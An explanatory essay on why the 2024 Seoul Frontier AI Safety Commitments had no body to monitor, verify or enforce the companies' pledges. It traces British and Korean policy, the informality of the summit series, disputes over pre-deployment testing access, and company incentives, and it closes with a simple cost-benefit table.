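# Why the Seoul AI safety commitments had no monitoring or enforcement body

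## What did the companies promise at Seoul, and what oversight did the text leave out?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments) are voluntary promises by AI companies about severe risks from their most advanced models. Sixteen companies made them on 21 May 2024, at the start of a two-day summit that South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted in Seoul and online. Four more have joined since. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, in France. The framework would state which severe risks the company tests for, which thresholds it sets and what it does when a model reaches one. The host governments set up no office to collect the frameworks, gave the companies no common form, and set no penalty for breaking a promise.

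The summit series had begun six months before Seoul, at Bletchley Park in England. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, 28 countries and the European Union encouraged developers to offer "context-appropriate transparency and accountability" on their plans for handling dangerous capabilities. A smaller group of governments and companies went a little further in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), where governments accepted an "increasing role" in seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models. The UK also launched its AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests such models. According to *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS, the participants wanted a follow-up roughly every six months, first in South Korea and then in France.

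At Seoul the companies themselves signed a list of specific promises with a date attached, which had not happened at Bletchley. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy, traces the list to frameworks that three of the signatories had already adopted.

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) identifies the three as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the companies furthest ahead were promising something close to their existing practice. The rest had until the Paris summit on 10–11 February 2025 (*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus*, 2025).

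### Who signed, and what they signed

Nine of the original sixteen signatories are headquartered in the United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu.ai (China). On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, the British government added four names to its web page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), with a one-line note of the change. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as the chip designer Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic AI, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai.

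The promises below follow the wording in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial full copy of the original sixteen-company version. It has eight numbered commitments under three "outcomes".

Outcome 1 concerns the management of risk and takes up five of the eight:

- Commitment I: assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
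- Commitment II: set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless mitigated, and assess whether a model has crossed them.
- Commitment III: explain how mitigations will keep risks within those thresholds.
- Commitment IV: set out in advance what happens if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".
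- Commitment V: keep investing in the ability to do all of this.

Outcome 2, on accountability, contains only commitment VI, in which companies promise to follow the first five, assign staff and resources, and keep reviewing their "internal accountability and governance frameworks". Outcome 3 is about openness to outsiders. Commitment VII covers what companies disclose, and commitment VIII covers outsiders' role in judging them. The companies also affirmed a list of existing good practices, such as red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses) and protecting unreleased model weights from theft.

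Each company promises to write its own safety framework and then follow it, which makes compliance harder to check than it looks. Anyone can find out online whether a framework exists. Judging whether its contents satisfy commitments I to V takes a careful reader and an agreed standard. Finding out whether the company follows it takes information from inside the company.

### What oversight would consist of

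Monitoring means that someone other than the company regularly collects information on whether the company is keeping a promise. Verification means checking that what the company reports is true, for example by audit, inspection or independent testing. Enforcement means penalizing a company that breaks its promise, for example with expulsion or a fine. Much of this work depends on a secretariat, a standing office that keeps records, runs meetings and follows up promises between summits. It also depends on a reporting template, a fixed set of questions that every signatory answers so that readers can compare the answers.

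Other fields define verification slightly differently. The Accountability Framework's *Verification* (2022), a definition for corporate pledges, emphasizes that the checking is done by people outside the operation or entity being assessed. Arms-control specialists use the word more broadly. A United Nations expert panel, in a definition quoted by the disarmament institute UNIDIR, used "verification" to cover collecting information, analysing it and judging compliance. A separate United Nations document splits those activities into steps and adds that verification is political as well as technical. This also applies to company pledges, because even with perfect information, someone needs the standing to declare that a company has broken its pledge.

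### Monitoring: a recipient without a name

The word "monitor" appears twice in the Seoul commitments, both times for companies checking their own models. In commitment II they monitor how close a model is to a threshold, and in commitment V they monitor whether their mitigations are adequate.

Commitment VII comes closest to outside monitoring. Companies promise public transparency about how they carry out the first six commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They "should still share" any withheld details with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate". This requires someone to receive the information, but it leaves nearly every choice to the company. The company weighs its commercial secrets against the benefit to society,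 and no outsider has a right to review its judgment. It also chooses which actors to trust. The drafters did not specify who appoints the "appointed body".

They did define "home government", as the government of the country where a company has its headquarters. By that definition, the sixteen original signatories have six home governments. The United Kingdom, which co-hosted the summit and had the first AI safety institute, is not one of them unless London-based Google DeepMind is counted separately from Google. China is the home government of Zhipu.ai and, since February 2025, of MiniMax and 01.ai. But China is not listed in either the leaders' declaration or the ministers' statement, which the Australian government reproduces in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The most likely recipient for three of the twenty signatories is therefore a government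 that signed neither text.

The governments that did sign took on no matching duty. The leaders "note" the Seoul commitments, a less warm word than "welcome", which they use for their own statement on safety science in the next paragraph. Ministers recognised a role in "promoting credible external evaluations" and planned to work on risk thresholds before the French summit. Neither the leaders' document nor the ministers' commits a government to request the information in commitment VII, read it or act on it.

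The AI safety institutes were an obvious candidate to oversee the commitments, but the text never mentions them. On the day of the announcement, the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* said that developers would take input from governments and AI safety institutes when setting their thresholds. Commitment II refers only to "trusted actors, including organisations' respective home governments as appropriate", so a company could comply without consulting any institute. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) did not give the institutes the task either. In it, ten countries and the EU listed possible joint work for them, including shared tests and "the monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents", but not following up the companies' promises.

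The summits also had no permanent staff who could have taken on oversight. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that whichever government hosts a summit also supplies its secretariat. He suggests a permanent secretariat, which could, among other things, follow up with companies on their Seoul promises. The British government kept a web page listing the signatories, but the commitments did not instruct it to do more.

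### No common format, and one date

A recipient would also have had trouble comparing what the companies sent. The text lists topics for a safety framework to cover, but it includes no specific questions to answer and no standard layout. A note on thresholds lets companies define them by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment contexts "and/or other relevant risk factors". Suppose one company sets its limit at a model that gives real help to a novice building a biological weapon, and another at some estimated probability of mass casualties. Both limits fit the note, and there is no simple way to tell which is stricter.

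Outsiders wrote their own criteria for judging the companies' frameworks instead. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposed one set four months after Seoul and identified only one earlier proposal, a list of nine criteria. Stelling, Murray and colleagues later scored twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). These are serious attempts at comparison, but no signatory agreed at Seoul to be judged by any of them, so a company that scores badly can reply that it never accepted the criteria.

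The commitments set only one deadline, the French summit. After that, the companies promise to review "continuously" and invest "continually", so outsiders have no date by which to expect a report. The original text sets no separate deadline for companies that joined later, so read literally, it gave the four that joined in February 2025 three days to comply.

The companies also reserved the right to let their approaches "evolve", and promised to provide transparency about such changes, "including their reasons, through public updates". This promise has some value because outsiders can compare two versions of a framework and see whether a company dropped a safeguard without explaining why. But it doesn't require advance notice or anyone's consent, so a company can weaken its framework and still keep the promise by publishing its reasons.

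### Verification: "how, if at all"

Under commitment I, companies agree to consider results from outside evaluations "as appropriate", such as those by independent evaluators or their home governments, but they don't have to give any evaluator access. Only commitment VIII mentions outside checks on whether a company follows its own framework. It requires the company to explain "how, if at all, external actors" take part, so a company can comply by stating that none do.

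The notes at the end contain a more demanding sentence: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." On a generous reading, this rules out any threshold so vague that no outsider could tell when a model had crossed it. But commitment II assigns the assessment to the company, and the note names no one else. Stelling and colleagues judged the frameworks that followed to be worded so vaguely that it was difficult to "determine whether commitments have been kept".

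Some of the Seoul text has the same defect. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, assessed which companies already complied with each of the eight paragraphs. It marked Commitment V "too meta to evaluate", along with Commitment VI, the only one under the accountability outcome.

### Enforcement: nothing, and an argument for why that might do

The text has no complaints procedure, no method for declaring a breach and no provision for removing a company from the list. Even the promise not to build or release a dangerous model depends on the company's own judgement, since under commitment IV companies proceed only if "they assess" that the remaining risk is below the threshold. The documents the hosts published at the summit do not record whether anyone proposed a sanction. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which examines the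 Seoul commitments alongside earlier American pledges and the companies' own policies, rates accountability under them as "failing" because their only mechanism is self-reporting without outside verification.

The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, described the commitments more favourably. In it, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak claimed that they "ensure" companies will provide "transparency and accountability on their plans". The words "on their plans", which carry over from the Bletchley Declaration, narrow the claim, because a company can account fully for a plan without showing anyone that it followed it. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI gave a better defence in the same release. He expected the commitments to "help the public to judge whether individual companies are doing enough for safety".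 On this view, the public does the monitoring, using the frameworks that companies publish.

Outsiders can check the simplest promise, which was to publish a safety policy, without anyone's permission. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve of the twenty signatories as having published one. The public has much less information about whether companies keep the promises inside those policies. Belfield gives the example of a policy that requires a certain level of cybersecurity for a certain class of model. A monitor could check whether the security was really at that level. The public cannot, and METR can only do so if the company gives it access.

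| What a monitored pledge needs | What the Seoul commitments supplied |
|---|---|
| Named recipient | "Trusted actors", including home governments or an undefined "appointed body", "as appropriate"; no government undertook to collect anything |
| Reporting template | A list of topics for each framework; no fixed questions, and a free choice of how to define thresholds |
| Timetable | One deadline, the summit in France; after it, public updates when a company changes its approach |
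| Verification | Outside evaluations "as appropriate", and an explanation of "how, if at all" outsiders take part |
| Finding of breach | A note that assessing breaches of thresholds "should be possible"; the company does the assessing, and nobody rules on breaches of the pledge itself |
| Sanction | None, including no procedure for removing a signatory |

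## Why did the host governments not set up a monitoring body?

There is no known first-hand account of how officials and companies drafted the Seoul commitments, so any explanation for the lack of a monitoring body has to rest on what British and Korean officials said around the time of the summit and what they were doing elsewhere. Four explanations have some support: the British government did not want to regulate AI companies yet, most signatories had their headquarters outside both host countries, the summit series had no institution behind it, and officials saw the pledge as a first step towards regulation.

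A point is documented if an official stated it in public or a government published it, reported if a journalist or participant relayed it, and inferred if it fits the facts but nobody involved has given it as the reason. The background facts for all four explanations are documented or reported, but the claim that those facts explain the lack of a monitoring body is inferred in each case. The hosts may never have discussed such a body, so it isn't certain that anyone decided against one.

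### British policy: no rush to regulate

On 13 December 2023, six weeks after the Bletchley summit, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, whether to expect an AI bill in that session of Parliament. She said no and gave three reasons, recorded in the transcript *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). She said that no country fully understood the risks yet. She also said that a British law takes about a year to pass, while the next generation of models was due within six months. Finally, a law written too early could stifle innovation, a worry she said some EU members had about the EU's AI Act. She agreed that every country would have to legislate eventually, "but it is the timing that is important".

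Donelan was also unenthusiastic about new bodies, telling the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that a standalone AI regulator would duplicate the work of existing regulators and take a long time to set up. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, asked about a much smaller measure, a one-clause bill obliging existing regulators to have regard to the government's AI principles. The government had said in a March 2023 white paper that it expected to pass such a law, but Donelan would not commit to that either. Since the government was in no hurry to bind its own regulators, it was unlikely to sponsor an international monitor five months after the hearing, though this is an inference from its general attitude.

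The UK government then set out its formal policy on 6 February 2024 in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), its response to a public consultation on the white paper. Ministers again ruled out a "rush to regulate", but predicted that every jurisdiction would eventually want binding rules for developers of the most capable models. They stated that the AI Safety Institute "is not a regulator", and planned to spend 2024 encouraging companies to develop their safety policies, including "responsible capability scaling", which means deciding in advance how to manage the risks of more capable models. Donelan had already called on the leading companies to adopt this as a minimum. The companies promised something close to it at Seoul, so the British government got much of the substance it had been asking for.

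This documented policy explains the lack of enforcement well, but it explains the lack of monitoring poorly. Ministers had written that they would consider legislation only if they were not sufficiently confident that "all relevant parties" would implement voluntary measures effectively. Applying that test requires someone to check whether the companies are keeping their promises. In the same document, the UK government acknowledged that competition between companies meant it would have to be "highly vigilant" about compliance, and that voluntary measures would become much harder to govern if more firms built highly capable models. Donelan had dealt with seven companies before Bletchley, and sixteen signed at Seoul. On the government's own reasoning, the case for a monitor was getting stronger, and asking for regular reports would not have required a law.

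There was also a recent warning that companies might not keep voluntary commitments. At Bletchley, four major developers had agreed to let the AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of them had not yet done so. Computer Weekly asked the science department whether voluntary commitments were enough in light of this, and when it would push for mandatory ones. A spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" and praised the range of countries that the companies came from. The spokesperson gave no date for mandatory commitments and did not mention access for testing.

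MPs tried again on 23 May, the day after the summit ended, when the junior technology minister Saqib Bhatti presented its results. Chris Bryant, for the Labour opposition, asked whether companies were still "marking their own homework" and whether they had kept the promises they made at Bletchley. Donelan had used the same phrase in December, when she told the committee that the companies themselves were uneasy about the arrangement. The House of Commons' *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) records Bhatti's confirmation that "these are voluntary agreements" and his statement that the government would not be afraid to legislate "when the time is right". He said the institute had carried out its first tests of models before release, but did not say which companies had given it access.

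Prime Minister Rishi Sunak called a general election on 22 May, the second day of the summit. His ministers had promised an update on possible new duties for AI developers by the end of 2024, but they lost office in July. A backbench peer's separate Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill failed to pass before Parliament closed, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *AI Seoul Summit Rundown*. Bryant had told the Commons that Labour would bring in binding rules requiring companies to report before training models above a certain capability, test them for safety and protect them from theft. Labour won the election, but its government's AI update of September 2026 still listed no bill on frontier AI. The change of government may help explain why the UK government did so little to follow up that summer, but it doesn't explain the text itself, which the companies had signed the day before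 Sunak called the election.

### Jurisdiction: fourteen of the sixteen had headquarters outside both host countries

Only two of the sixteen original signatories, Naver and Samsung Electronics, have their headquarters in a host country, South Korea. None is British, and nine are American. Bhatti, however, told the House of Commons that the UK was among the countries whose companies had signed. He may have been thinking of Google DeepMind, which shares a single entry on the list of signatories with its American parent.

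Foreign headquarters made enforcement harder but not impossible. A host government has no general power to inspect an office in California or to fine a company for what it does entirely abroad, but it can set conditions for selling to customers in its own country. Britain was doing this in 2024 for smart speakers and other connected devices. Under its product security law, a manufacturer has to meet minimum security requirements before anyone can sell its devices to British customers, wherever it is based. The UK government described that law in its February response and promised to consider whether any future rules for AI developers would also need to apply beyond its borders. Similar conditions for AI models would have needed new legislation, which ministers had already decided against for the time being.

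Monitoring requires much less power, because a government can ask companies for information. Before Bletchley, Donelan asked seven frontier AI companies to publish their safety policies, and all seven did so before the summit. As she told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, the vast majority of such companies are based in America. Her department had also published a guide to nine safety practices, from testing models for dangerous capabilities to auditing their training data, so that people could "compare and contrast" the companies' policies. Britain could have turned this guide into a reporting template by adding a few more specific questions, sent it to the sixteen signatories, and published the answers, along with the names of any companies that didn't reply. It could not have punished those companies or checked the answers, but it would have had a record of what each company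 reported in a form that allowed comparison.

South Korea had more authority than Britain over two of the signatories, Naver and Samsung. As their home government, it was one of the "trusted actors" with whom companies promised to share details they withheld from the public. It could have asked both companies for that information regardless of what the other fourteen did. So a lack of jurisdiction cannot be the whole explanation for South Korea either.

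The argument is more persuasive when applied to diplomacy. The law firm Freshfields considered it especially significant that both American and Chinese companies had signed, given how differently their countries regulate technology. British ministers also wanted China involved. When the MP Mark Logan asked about the Chinese signatory Zhipu.ai, Bhatti told the House of Commons that it was "really important for China to be in the room". A monitor run by the two hosts would have required a Chinese company to report regularly to two foreign governments. Letting China help run it might have reassured Zhipu.ai, but the nine American companies could then have objected to sending sensitive details to a body that included Chinese officials.

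Negotiators may have preferred a long and varied list of signatories to a stricter text with fewer names. The science department's reply to Computer Weekly fits this, since it presented the spread of countries as the main achievement. But neither Donelan nor Bhatti gave jurisdiction or Chinese participation as a reason for leaving out a monitor. The influence of the documented headquarters count on the drafting is an inference.

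### A summit series without an institution

When sixteen companies signed at Seoul, the summits had no treaty, no formal membership, no budget of their own and no secretariat. The closest thing to an insider's explanation is *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that appeared eight months later. Henry de Zoete, one of its main authors, advised Sunak on AI until July 2024, led the British work on the Bletchley summit and was the UK's co-lead negotiator for Seoul. The UK government's official biography, *Henry De Zoete*, confirms those roles and lists him as the current director of the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute). Organisers of previous summits also took part in a workshop that informed the memo.

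The paper says that organising the summits without formal structures "encouraged this initial buy-in" from governments and others. Each host could shape its summit around its own interests, which gave its leader a reason to get personally involved. The leader's involvement raised the summit's profile, and negotiators could use the publicity to get commitments from participants. Governments also did not have to give up any autonomy to a permanent body. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, also reports that states and others appreciated the summits' informality.

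The claim counts as reported because a participant helped write it, but it is about the whole series of summits. The memo does not describe how the Seoul commitments were drafted, and it gives no example of a government or company that would have stayed away from a more formal summit. The authors acknowledge that the high-level support may have come from the efforts of the host countries' leaders. De Zoete also had a stake in presenting the summits he worked on as a success, and two of the thirty authors worked for Google DeepMind, which was covered by the pledge. The memo notes that not every author agrees with every recommendation.

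Velasco and colleagues also point out that the AI summits developed in an unusual order. Countries normally agree a treaty and create an organisation, whose secretariat then arranges the meetings, as with the annual climate conferences under the 1992 United Nations climate convention. The AI summits began with no organisation behind them. This made them quick and cheap to start, which mattered when Seoul followed Bletchley by only six months, but Velasco and colleagues warn that it may make negotiations harder if governments later want a permanent structure.

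They describe three forms that a secretariat could take:

| Model | How it works | Existing examples | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light coordination | The host does most of the work, perhaps with a small group or with the previous and next hosts | G7, G20 | Patchy records, and knowledge lost between summits |
| Hybrid | A small core team stays on from one summit to the next, and each host adds its own staff | The OECD's support for the G20 | Needs continuing funds, and may respond more slowly than the host's own staff |
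| Formal secretariat | An independent, permanent office runs the administration and can track commitments between summits | The UN and ASEAN secretariats | Expensive, slow to negotiate, and dependent on trust in whoever houses it |

The last drawback is a particular problem for AI. An existing organisation could house a formal secretariat, as the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, already does for the Global Partnership on AI, an older intergovernmental initiative. But China is not a member of the OECD, and Velasco and colleagues cite this as an example of how the choice of organisation could undermine trust. The same objection would have applied to a monitor of the Seoul commitments, because the signatories included a Chinese company. Velasco and colleagues recommend the hybrid model, partly because it could start small and grow.

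Meanwhile, each summit had come to rely on the next one in place of a secretariat. The memo argues that regular meetings help to keep participants accountable, and gives the example of the companies' promise at Seoul to present their frameworks in Paris. Having to present to heads of government on a fixed date does put some pressure on a company, but it leaves the follow-up to whichever country hosts next. Each host chose its own agenda, and the memo warns that a new host may neglect work its predecessors started. Britain and South Korea could set a deadline for the French summit, but they could not oblige France to spend any time on it.

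The informality of the summit series can explain why there was no independent international monitor, but not why neither host assigned someone to keep track of sixteen companies. The series already had a small secretariat for a different task. At Bletchley, governments had commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety, with Bengio as its chair and an advisory panel drawn from 30 countries. Britain supplied the staff from within its AI Safety Institute, Bhatti told the House of Commons, and they had an interim version ready in about six months. None of this needed a treaty. Summarising research is less contentious than judging companies, and a host might well have feared losing signatories if it offered to judge them. But the report shows that a host could lend a few officials to a job it thought important without an international institution.

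### A first step, with no date for the second

British officials usually described Seoul as one stage in a longer process. In an interview during the summit, reported in LBC's *AI safety summits could help shape UK legislation, Technology Secretary says* (2024), Donelan argued that a law must not be out of date by the time it is published. She said the summits were helping governments understand the risks before they legislated. In the UK government's closing press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, she called the agreements the start of "Phase Two", in which companies would set their own risk thresholds and governments would work together on shared ones. Bengio welcomed the companies' pledge but told reporters that it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures" (Computer Weekly).

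The Korean government's position is harder to establish. In the same press release, Lee Jong-Ho, South Korea's science minister, named safety, innovation and inclusion as the goals that countries had agreed on. He promised to strengthen cooperation among AI safety institutes, share Korean experience with low-power AI chips, and carry the results forward to France. He did not mention monitoring companies, and his statement does not show whether the government planned to add oversight later.

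The governments had some reason to wait. In May 2024 many of the signatories had not yet published a safety framework, and governments had not agreed on thresholds, so a monitor would have had little to compare. The AI Safety Institute was six months old. If officials had written detailed reporting rules then, they might have settled on the wrong measurements, a risk Donelan repeatedly raised about legislation.

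But a staged approach can include dates and reporting duties from the start, and the British government had heard such a proposal before Bletchley from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank. CLTR's *Our work related to the UK AI Safety Summit* expressed the hope that the first summit would start to move AI governance from broad voluntary promises towards enforcement. Companies would make more detailed versions of the pledges they had already given the White House, worded so that outsiders could easily verify them. Governments would commit to introducing reporting requirements, which the paper described as achievable and a meaningful step towards enforcement, and to regulating by a certain date, such as the end of 2024.

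CLTR accepted that governments might not be ready to choose specific regulatory powers by November 2023. It proposed that they start by gathering information while they worked out the rest. This answers the objection that ministers did not yet know enough to regulate, because regular reports would have helped them learn. At the time, the think tank was speaking to several teams in Donelan's department and running workshops with the government's Office for AI. It is documented that officials had access to these ideas, but it is not known whether anyone put them to the companies before Seoul or what the companies replied.

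The Seoul commitments followed the first part of this advice to some extent, since they were more specific than most earlier pledges and had a deadline. They did not include the reporting requirements or a date for regulation. It is documented that officials presented the pledge as a first step, but this only weakly explains why there was no monitoring body, because nobody set a time for the next step or said what would trigger it.

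CLTR had also warned that the Bletchley summit would by default centre on company chief executives and national leaders. It expected many of the important agreements to be settled beforehand, so it wanted independent experts involved in the preparations as a "counterweight to industry interests".

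## What did companies gain from a pledge without a monitor?

By the time of the Seoul summit, several leading AI companies had publicly asked for some regulation, and Anthropic had asked for compulsory outside testing. So a general dislike of oversight can't fully explain why companies accepted a pledge without a monitor. Signing brought good publicity and carried little risk if nobody checked what a company did afterwards. But the lack of a monitor also hurt companies that meant to keep their word, because outsiders could not easily tell them apart from the others. The companies' public positions are documented, but the idea that their interests shaped the text is an inference.

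### What companies asked for in public

In June 2023, New Statesman's *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week* reported that all the major AI labs were pushing for some regulation, but that it was unclear how far they wanted it to go or who should bear the burden. A month earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told a US Senate hearing that he supported creating an agency to license the most capable models.

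Anthropic's proposal was more detailed. In comments to a US government agency, Anthropic (2023) recommended requiring external red teaming before a company releases an advanced system. Either a central body such as NIST, the US standards agency, or outside researchers with access to the model could run the tests. Anthropic wanted auditors who understood machine learning, could protect valuable intellectual property and would keep their assessments "robust but lightweight". It repeated the call for outside testing in *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024), two months before Seoul.

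These proposals covered testing whether a model is dangerous. A monitor of the Seoul commitments would also have had to check whether a company was following its own safety framework, which is more intrusive. An early version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* says that its commitments mainly concern internal testing and development, where outsiders see very little.

At Seoul, the UK government published statements from people connected with thirteen of the sixteen signatories. None asked for a monitoring body or argued against one. Anna Makanju of OpenAI was "particularly glad" about the emphasis on refining approaches alongside the science. Nick Clegg of Meta looked forward to "continued streamlining of international initiatives". David Zapolsky of Amazon agreed that companies should be transparent about how they were honouring their global commitments. Dan Hendrycks, a safety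 adviser to xAI, thought the pledge would help lay the foundation for "concrete domestic regulation". These quotations were for a celebratory press release, so they are weak evidence of what companies wanted in private.

METR found that, before the summit, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks covering threats such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that copy themselves, and that all three frameworks included a commitment to test whether a model was approaching a dangerous level of capability. Such frameworks were recent. When Britain asked seven companies for their safety policies before the Bletchley summit, only Anthropic had published a policy on responsible capability scaling, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Safety Policies*.

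A broad pledge could help these three by putting their competitors under similar expectations. In *Red teaming and model evaluations*, its reply to the British request, Anthropic said it hoped to encourage a "race to the top" in safety and welcomed the additional companies that had joined voluntary commitments at the White House. But the race only works if competitors change what they do, which gives a company reason to want monitoring as well as many signatories.

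### The promise of early access

Companies had already made the British government a promise that was hard to check. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) traces it to a May 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where Rishi Sunak persuaded the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to let officials test their models before release. In June he announced that the companies would give "early or priority access". The two sides had negotiated that wording, but not what it would mean in practice.

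Officials then asked for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone who has them can use to run it. The companies considered this unacceptable. The officials dropped the request when they realized they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, and privately conceded that asking had been a mistake. Company staff might also watch the tests and adjust their models to pass. As a compromise, the labs agreed not to keep logs of the institute's tests, and the testers agreed not to enter classified information.

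Accounts of what companies promised at Bletchley differ. In the chair's statement on safety testing, which the UK government published on 2 November 2023, companies and governments recognised the importance of working together on tests, but no company explicitly promised access to the British institute. A week later, the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) gave a stronger version, in which ministers welcomed "commitments from companies in attendance" to allow testing before deployment. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic made the promise before the summit.

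The institute gave a more favourable account of its access than Politico, which reported in April 2024, according to Computer Weekly, that three of four developers had yet to provide it. In AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published just before the Seoul summit, its chair, Ian Hogarth, wrote that the institute had tested a frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement from the leading companies". Both accounts could be true if only one of the four developers had given access by April. That one may have been Google, since TIME's sources later said the institute had tested Gemini Ultra before release. However, techUK's *Third progress report towards ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*, a trade association's summary of the institute's earlier report, lists both Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the companies whose systems the institute had begun testing.

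MPs could not settle the matter either. After the Seoul summit, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the government which models the institute had been unable to test and whether any developer had refused access, and asked it to name any that had. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* quotes the committee's warning that the reports, "if true", would undermine the institute's mission. Computer Weekly asked the science department similar questions and got no answer.

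Access improved later. According to TIME, the institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their releases, and CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all shared models before deployment. So the April 2024 finding is evidence of delay rather than permanent refusal. But the delay seems to have had few consequences for the companies. All four companies on the Ada Lovelace Institute's list signed the Seoul commitments within a month of the Politico report, and no government publicly asked any of them to account for the earlier promise before they signed.

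### Secrets, security and immature science

Companies that intended to keep their promises could still have good reasons to be wary of a monitor. A monitor that held model weights would be a target for thieves and foreign spies. The labs also feared that giving weights to one government would make it harder to refuse others, including undemocratic ones (TIME). Anthropic's conditions for auditors and the Seoul commitments' exception for "sensitive commercial information" reflect the same concern.

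How much this matters depends on what the monitor asks for. A company can report the date of its last test for biological risks, the result, and who approved the release without handing over its weights. Some of those answers would still be sensitive, but a monitor could keep them confidential and publish only whether the company had followed its own procedure. The compromise over logs shows that companies and officials could negotiate this kind of arrangement once they discussed specifics.

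The "evolving state of the science", which the signatories noted at the start of their commitments, is a better reason to avoid fixed standards. Even in January 2025, the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told TIME that evaluations were not good enough to rule out every risk, and that some of the necessary experiments could only take place inside the labs. A monitor in 2024 could not have certified a model as safe, but it could have asked whether a company had run the tests it promised.

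### The critics' reading

Several critics saw the missing oversight as the point of the arrangement. In Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review* (2024), Adam Cantwell-Corn of the campaign group Connected by Data called self-regulation a "classic play by powerful industries to deflect and stave off mandatory regulation". Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute worried more that if governments add accountability later, industry may already have written most of the rules. He wanted regulators to negotiate with companies only once they had the power to keep a product off the market, because under a voluntary system the companies "can simply decide to walk away".

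TIME's account of the access negotiations supports Davies's point about leverage. Officials believed it was more important to keep the labs friendly than to press them, because the institute needed their cooperation to do its job. A host government in that position would hesitate to propose a monitor that might annoy the labs, even if none of them had complained.

The evidence that the pledge delayed a law is mixed. Michelle Donelan ruled out an early AI bill five months before Seoul, so the Seoul commitments cannot explain that decision, although companies had already made other voluntary promises. In January 2025 the Labour government agreed that legislation was necessary and promised a consultation "shortly", according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent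 Security Incidents* (2026) reported that, as of August 2026, the AI minister still defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out a law.

In November 2025 Sunak told the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate", because companies were working well with the researchers in London who tested their models. Olson (2025), in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, presents this as a considerable softening of his earlier view. By then Sunak was an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic. His remark shows that voluntary cooperation can be used to argue against legislation, though not that companies signed for that reason.

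### When a company signs, and when it keeps its word

A simple calculation helps separate these motives. Suppose that signing a pledge brings a company a benefit *B*, such as publicity, influence or less pressure for a law. Keeping the promise costs *c*, which might include staff time and delayed releases. If the company breaks the promise, it loses *L* with probability *p*, or *pL* on average.

A company that has signed keeps its promise if *pL* is greater than *c*. It signs if *B* is greater than the smaller of *c* and *pL*, because after signing it will keep or break the promise, whichever loses it less. In the invented numbers below, *L* is fixed at 50 and a monitor raises *p* from 0.2 to 0.6.

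| Situation | *B* | *c* | *pL* | What the company does | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-cost company, no monitor | 15 | 20 | 10 | Signs and breaks the promise | 5 |
| High-cost company, monitor | 15 | 20 | 30 | Stays out | 0 |
| High-cost company, monitor, signing worth more | 25 | 20 | 30 | Signs and keeps the promise | 5 |
| Low-cost company, no monitor | 15 | 8 | 10 | Signs and keeps the promise | 7 |
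| Low-cost company, monitor | 15 | 8 | 30 | Signs and keeps the promise | 7 |
| Low-cost company, monitor, signing worth more | 25 | 8 | 30 | Signs and keeps the promise | 17 |

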